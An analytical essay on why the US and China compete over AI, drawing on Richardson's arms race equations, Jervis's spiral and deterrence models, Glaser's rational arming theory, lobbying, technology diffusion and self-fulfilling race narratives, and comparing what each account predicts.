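Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while he was serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model has two states with arms stocks *x* and *y*:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of each equation is how fast that state's stock is growing. The first state builds faster the more its rival has (*k* is its reaction) and slower the more it has itself, because arms are expensive (*a* is its restraint). Its grievance, *g*, adds a fixed amount to that rate, which is negative if the state is content. The second equation has the same form for the rival.

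Suppose the two states are identical and start level. Each stock then grows at a rate of (*k* − *a*)*x* + *g*, and growth stops when

*x* = *g* / (*a* − *k*).

With a reaction of 0.5, a restraint of 1 and a grievance of 1, both stocks settle at 1/0.5 = 2. Raising the reaction to 1.2 makes each stock *x* grow at a rate of 0.2*x* + 1, which is always positive, so the stocks grow without limit. If the rates are yearly, each stock grows from zero to about 9 after five years and 32 after ten.

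Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, derives the condition for states that differ. Let *X* and *Y* be the distances of the two stocks from the point where growth stops. The grievances cancel out, leaving

d*X*/d*t* = *kY* − *aX* and d*Y*/d*t* = *lX* − *bY*.

If both distances change in proportion to exp(λ*t*), these equations require (λ + *a*)(λ + *b*) = *kl*, or

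λ² + (*a* + *b*)λ + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0.

This equation has two real solutions. They add up to −(*a* + *b*), which is negative, and their product is *ab* − *kl*. If the product is positive, both solutions must be negative, and the distances shrink to zero. If it is negative, one solution is positive and the stocks move ever further from the balance point. The race therefore settles down when

*ab* > *kl*.

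Because the condition multiplies the two reactions, a calm state can steady a nervous one. If one state has a reaction of 2 and the other 0.3, with restraint and grievance at 1 for both, the product is 0.6, which is below the limit of 1. The nervous state settles at 7.5 and the calm one at 3.25. Adding a third state can have the opposite effect. Two states with reactions of 0.6 settle down, but if three states each react that strongly to both of the others, each has a combined reaction of 1.2, which exceeds its restraint, and the race escalates.

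The condition doesn't include grievances, so two states can race without any quarrel. With a reaction of 1.2, a restraint of 1 and a grievance of −1, equal stocks shrink if they start below 5 and grow without limit if they start above it. Richardson suspected that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" was defensive.

Richardson tested the model on the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from a total of £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each yearly increase against the total, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, with the increase about £0.73 larger for every extra pound in the total. But he had only four points, and because he had added the two alliances' budgets together, he could estimate only the difference between reaction and restraint. Four governments that ignored each other and expanded their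 armies for domestic reasons could have produced the same line.

Later researchers have had the same difficulty. Smith's *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020) reports that most surveys find little evidence of stable equations of this kind. The evidence was better for India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Researchers can also keep changing what they measure and which years they include until they find the result they expected.

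AI might weaken the restraint in the model. A missile costs money and earns none, while a data centre can pay for itself. If AI also helps to build better AI, a large stock speeds up growth instead of slowing it. That would change what happens to a lead. For two states that differ only in their stocks, subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(*x* − *y*)/d*t* = −(*k* + *a*)(*x* − *y*).

Leads therefore shrink, even in a race that grows without limit, because the laggard has more to react to and the leader has more to pay for. In an intelligence explosion, *a* could become so negative that *k* + *a* fell below zero, and the lead would then grow. Smith describes an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that such increasing returns make Richardson's approach obsolete. They expect the dominant state to become more dominant and its weaker opponents to turn to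 other methods, such as terrorism.

The course of a race also depends on what states react to and how quickly. If each reacts only to the gap between its rival's stock and its own, the race always settles down, because neither reacts once their stocks are equal. Richardson thought this explanation was incomplete, since arms races do happen. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) finds that slow reactions can produce repeating cycles of build-up, exhaustion, détente and new fear.

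In Richardson's model, if one state slows down, its rival does too. In the example where stocks settle at 2, removing one state's grievance lowers its own stock to 0.67 and its rival's to 1.33. In the race without limit, if one state froze its stock at 5, its rival would stop at 7. The first state would have ended the race unilaterally, but it would be behind. Real governments might not respond so mechanically. Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

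### Threats, concessions and misread motives

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied what leaders think, and especially how they misread each other. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching note on his 1976 book, describes two opposite mistakes.

In the spiral model, a government punishes its rival, hoping it will behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, so the government concludes that the punishment was too mild and increases it. In this way, two states with minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions, hoping to satisfy its rival. The rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the government finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it, goes too far and starts a war.

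The United States could make either mistake with its chip policy. In the spiral model, restricting chip sales frightens China into a greater effort, while in the deterrence model, loosening the restrictions leads Beijing to conclude that pressure works.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare, concessions are most dangerous when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, when its demands are illegitimate, when it is strong, and when it can use what it gains to take more. Two of these conditions favour refusing concessions on chips, because China is strong and chips can help it develop better AI. It is hardest to judge whether China is an aggressor and knows it. According to the same note, some aggressors sincerely think of themselves as victims, and concessions may be safer with them.

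One psychological explanation of spirals is that governments underestimate how threatening they look. They think circumstances forced them to act and assume the other side knows this. An American official who sees chip controls as obviously defensive may therefore take Chinese retaliation as proof of hostility.

A rival's actions rarely reveal its motives. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, points out that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. He thinks scholars need a government's archives to tell which, and its rivals don't have them. Even archives can be ambiguous. Some historians believe that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba to gain leverage over West Berlin, which sounds aggressive. But Jervis thinks he wanted that leverage largely to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which sounds defensive.

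Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would be satisfied with safety but cannot have it, for instance because of technology or because each feels safe only if it is stronger than the other. Superintelligence might create such a dilemma if whoever built it could disarm everyone else, because even a state with entirely peaceful intentions would threaten its rivals by finishing first. Reassurance about motives would then achieve little, and the two governments would have to restrict the technology itself.

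In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera criticises Jervis for not explaining how spirals work, and separates out those that stem from the security dilemma, in which a state protects itself in ways it knows will threaten others. Better information might stop a spiral that began with a misunderstanding, but it would do less for two governments that already understand each other and are both afraid.

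Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that the danger is smaller when defence is easier than attack, because misjudging a rival is then less dangerous. The evidence on which side military AI favours is mixed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that cheap drones and constant surveillance have made massed armoured attacks ruinously expensive in Ukraine, which favours defenders, but cyberweapons or AI-designed pathogens might favour attackers.

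### When racing is the rational choice

Charles Glaser, another political scientist, argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) that a state should arm if that is the best policy available, even though its build-up might provoke a war, because the alternatives are worse. The arms races to worry about are those in which a state makes itself less secure than it had to be.

In the magazine GW Research (2011), he summarises his wider theory that a state should consider its own motives, its material position and what it knows about its rival's motives. The material position includes the state's power and how easy defence is. The rival may want only security, or it may be "greedy", meaning it wants to expand.

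Suppose restraint is worth 10 to a state if its rival wants only security and 0 if the rival is greedy, while arming is worth 5 either way. The state should arm if it thinks the chance of a greedy rival is above 50%. If strong defences make restraint worth 4 against a greedy rival, the threshold rises to 83%. If restraint against a greedy rival could lead to foreign rule, and is therefore worth −15, the threshold falls to 20%. Two advisers who agree about China's motives can therefore disagree about racing because only one of them believes AI could give a state a decisive advantage.

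These figures assume that arming itself is safe. If the risk that hurried development leads to loss of control lowers the value of arming from 5 to 1, the last threshold rises from 20% to 36%. Glaser's approach can represent both the case for racing and the main objection to it, but it doesn't provide the numbers.

In GW Research, Glaser judges three arms races to have been mistakes: Germany's naval race with Britain before 1914, Japan's with the United States in the 1930s, and the American decision to put several warheads on each missile in the 1970s. He was fairly optimistic about the United States and China because the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons protect both, though he considered Taiwan a serious danger. AI could undermine that optimism, because a cyberattack can cross the Pacific in a fraction of a second and nuclear weapons protect a country only if AI doesn't enable its rival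 to defeat retaliation.

Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice for a greedy state is to deter it, but that an insecure state calls for more care because of the security dilemma. His theory treats each state as a single rational actor, which he admits is inaccurate. The theory can be used to identify an arms race as a mistake, but explaining why a government made it usually requires examining causes within the country.

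### Who profits from a foreign threat

Weapons manufacturers, armed forces and research agencies benefit when a government is afraid. Rendall and colleagues compare lobbying by AI companies with cases studied by the political scientist Jack Snyder. In those cases, groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

AI companies know more than officials do about what their unreleased models can do, and a government that fears China may give them contracts, cheap energy or lighter regulation. The costs are spread across so many people that hardly anyone objects. Scale AI's $249 million defence contract, for example, comes to about $1.66 for each of 150 million taxpayers.

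Transformer gives several examples of companies and investors using China as an argument. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran television advertisements about the race with China, and the group's chief executive argued against a patchwork of state laws. The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, while its suppliers warned Congress about Chinese spending. Several of President Trump's AI advisers have worked for companies or investors with a stake in the outcome, including Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale AI.

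The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the merging of economic and security goals "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that people use the race as an argument against regulation in both the US and China.

One good objection to this account is that some people who warn about China clearly believe what they say, as Transformer acknowledges. Another is that a threat can be both profitable and real.

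Nvidia has called export controls "misguided", while Anthropic wants them tightened. Each position fits the company's interests, since Nvidia sells chips to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese models. But if every position a company takes counts as self-interest, no evidence could refute the theory that companies act on their interests. Stronger evidence would be companies changing their view of China when their interests change. Mark Zuckerberg may be an example. He jogged in Tiananmen Square when Facebook was courting the Chinese government, and two years later, facing questions from the Senate about privacy, he warned that restrictions could let Chinese competitors get ahead.

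Amodei's call for a slowdown counts against the simplest version of the theory, because slowing down would probably cost Anthropic money. However, new rules can also protect established companies from newcomers. Critics of the industry have funders too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, supported two of the research groups that influenced President Biden's China policy, and that it once gave OpenAI $30 million.

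If domestic interests drive the competition, a Chinese slowdown would have little effect on US policy. Lobbyists could call the slowdown a trick or point to another threat. Agreements with China would do less to restrain the United States than lobbying rules, independent technical advice for officials and outside access to companies' data.

### Inventing AI or spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the idea that being first matters most. He concludes from past industrial revolutions that the countries that gained most were those that spread general-purpose technologies widely through their economies. In the late 19th century, Germany led in some of the most advanced new industries, such as chemicals. Ding argues that the United States still overtook other economies because it used new machinery in many industries and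 trained many ordinary engineers to work with it.

A follower could gain more from AI than the leader if it adopts AI more widely. If the leader's AI makes the businesses that use it 20% more productive, but only 30% of its economy uses it, its output rises by 6%. If the follower's older AI raises productivity by 15% and 70% of its economy uses it, its output rises by 10.5%.

Some Chinese officials seem to think along these lines. In an article cited by Transformer, China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Brookings reports that Chinese carmakers are putting AI assistants into their vehicles, and that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. But downloads don't show who benefits. Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, so Chinese research is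 making an American business more efficient. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than its scientific achievements suggest.

If Ding is right, a lead of a few months at the frontier has little effect on national power, and a country can take time over safety without losing much power as long as its businesses keep adopting existing AI. Governments would then have much less reason to race, even if they don't trust each other.

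The main objection to Ding's argument is that AI may not spread as electricity did. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, but capable AI agents might do much of the work of installing themselves. An intelligence explosion would need hardly any adoption outside the company that built the AI, because that company would be its most important user. Ding's evidence also concerns economic power over decades, so it can't rule out a military breakthrough that matters within a year.

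### A race for customers

The competition may be mostly about money. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes a view in which winning means economic supremacy, so the contest is "more like racing to secure oil rather than building nuclear weapons". In a simpler version, states hardly matter, and companies build better models because customers will pay for them.

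The behavior of private companies gives this account considerable support, because it does not depend on any government posing a threat. Brookings says that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Chinese companies give away models partly to attract users, whom they can then charge for support and cloud services.

The simple version can't explain everything governments do. Washington has stopped Nvidia from making profitable sales to China. Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help its own chipmakers, according to Brookings, although Chinese AI companies are short of computing power. Both policies cost some of each country's own companies money, but they make sense if governments are competing for industries or security.

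If commercial competition is the main cause of the race, American companies would keep competing with each other even if China paused, and a larger national lead wouldn't make them more careful. War would be less likely than in a struggle for domination, but loss of control could be just as likely. A government could reduce that danger on its own, though, by regulating its companies.

### How talk of a race can create one

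Even a false story about a race can have real effects, because governments that constantly hear about a race may start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed that people were increasingly talking about a race for AI, and that this partly reflected real changes in strategy. They considered the risks of the story separately from those of an actual race, such as an incentive to cut corners on safety.

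Suppose the American government would race if it saw more than a 30% chance that China was racing, and the Chinese government would race if it saw more than a 40% chance that the United States was. Both governments' estimates start at 20%, so neither races. A series of alarming speeches and advertisements then raises the American estimate to 35%. The United States starts a crash programme, China sees it and starts its own, and the speakers' warnings about China come true. Someone who looked only at the result couldn't tell that the race had been avoidable.

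The story can also weaken people who favour caution. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the opening line of the American AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it describes the mechanism directly. Rendall and colleagues also think China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. A group of British experts gave a similar warning in 2026, in essays described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

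Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, describe how policies can seem to confirm the story behind them. American export controls led Nvidia to make a less powerful chip, the H800, for the Chinese market. DeepSeek then used H800s to train a very good model, which gave each side new reason to continue the race. American officials saw the model as a sign that the controls had leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media saw it as a sign that the controls had failed and that China should rely on itself.

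National pride can have a similar effect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a study of the space race that stresses prestige. Once politicians have described a technology as a test of national greatness, coming second is humiliating even if the technology turns out to have little military value.

However, talk can start a race only if governments are undecided. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side races whatever it expects the other to do, so calmer language would make no difference. Refusing to mention a real race could also leave a government unprepared. The best evidence for this account would be that alarm in one country came first, the other country then changed its policy, and its officials privately recorded the alarm as their reason. American alarm is extensively documented in public, but nobody outside the Chinese government has seen records showing that China changed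 its policy in response.

### What each account predicts

| Account | Why states compete | If one side slows down | Effect of a larger lead | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action and reaction | Each side builds because the other does | The other slows too | The laggard speeds up and the gap closes, unless AI speeds its own progress | Build-ups that don't change when the rival's does |
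| Spiral | Each side's threats frighten the other | Tension falls if the other notices and believes it | The laggard becomes more afraid and hostile | A rival that responds to real concessions by demanding more |
| Deterrence | A rival with large aims sees weakness | The rival pushes harder | The rival becomes more cautious | A rival that responds to firmness with more aggression, and to concessions with its own |
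| Rational arming | Racing is safer than the alternatives | An insecure rival slows too, and a greedy one takes advantage | More security, unless it frightens an insecure rival | States that keep racing when they know restraint is safer |
| Domestic interests | Companies and agencies gain from fear | Little change | Little change, as lobbyists call the lead fragile | Companies that play down a threat even though fear of it would profit them |
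| Diffusion | States want long-term economic power | Little loss if adoption continues | Little gain without wide adoption | Lasting dominance by a country that led in research but used AI little |
| Commercial | Companies want customers and profit | Its competitors take its customers | Domestic competitors keep up the pressure | Companies that slow down when only their foreign competitors do |
| Self-fulfilling race | Talk of a race makes each side expect one | Fear falls if the slowdown is public and credible | The laggard takes it as proof of a race | A rival that was already racing before the talk began |

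The fear that a rival will win is closest to the deterrence model, in which slowing down encourages a dangerous opponent to take advantage. The fear of the race itself fits the accounts based on reaction, spirals and talk, in which a state's own efforts help to create the threat. The domestic, commercial and diffusion accounts fit neither fear well, because they suggest that much of the competition has little to do with the rival government's plans, or that being first is worth less than people with either fear assume.

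### Which accounts can be true together

These causes can reinforce each other. Companies competing for profit might exaggerate the Chinese threat to win favourable policies, and so persuade officials to adopt export controls. If the controls alarmed Beijing, the commercial contest would become a spiral. A remedy aimed at only one stage might fail, because by then each side could have good reason to fear the other.

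Richardson's model can help separate these causes because it has one term for reaction to a rival and a separate fixed term, which he called grievance, that can also stand for domestic pressure such as lobbying or demand from customers. In a hypothetical example, two pairs of identical states all have a restraint of 1. The first pair has a reaction of 0.5 and a fixed term of 1, while the second has a reaction of 0.1 and a fixed term of 1.8. Stocks settle at 2 in both pairs, so they look the same from outside. If one state in each pair then gives up its whole stock, its rival's falls to 1 in the first pair but only to 1.8 in the second. Researchers could find out which pair the United States and China resemble by watching what one does when the other is unexpectedly delayed.

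Some of these accounts make conflicting predictions about the same decision. The spiral model predicts that China would become less hostile if the United States loosened its chip controls, while the deterrence model predicts that China would make new demands. Each model could still be right about a different issue. Chinese leaders might want only security in AI but be determined to change the status quo over Taiwan. Reassurance would then work on AI and fail on Taiwan.

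Ding's theory conflicts with the idea of a decisive advantage only if both apply at the same time. Adoption might determine which economy gains most from AI for years, until systems that can do their own research make leading at the frontier matter much more. A government that expects this has to spread today's AI widely and also decide whether to race for those systems before anyone knows when, or whether, they will arrive.
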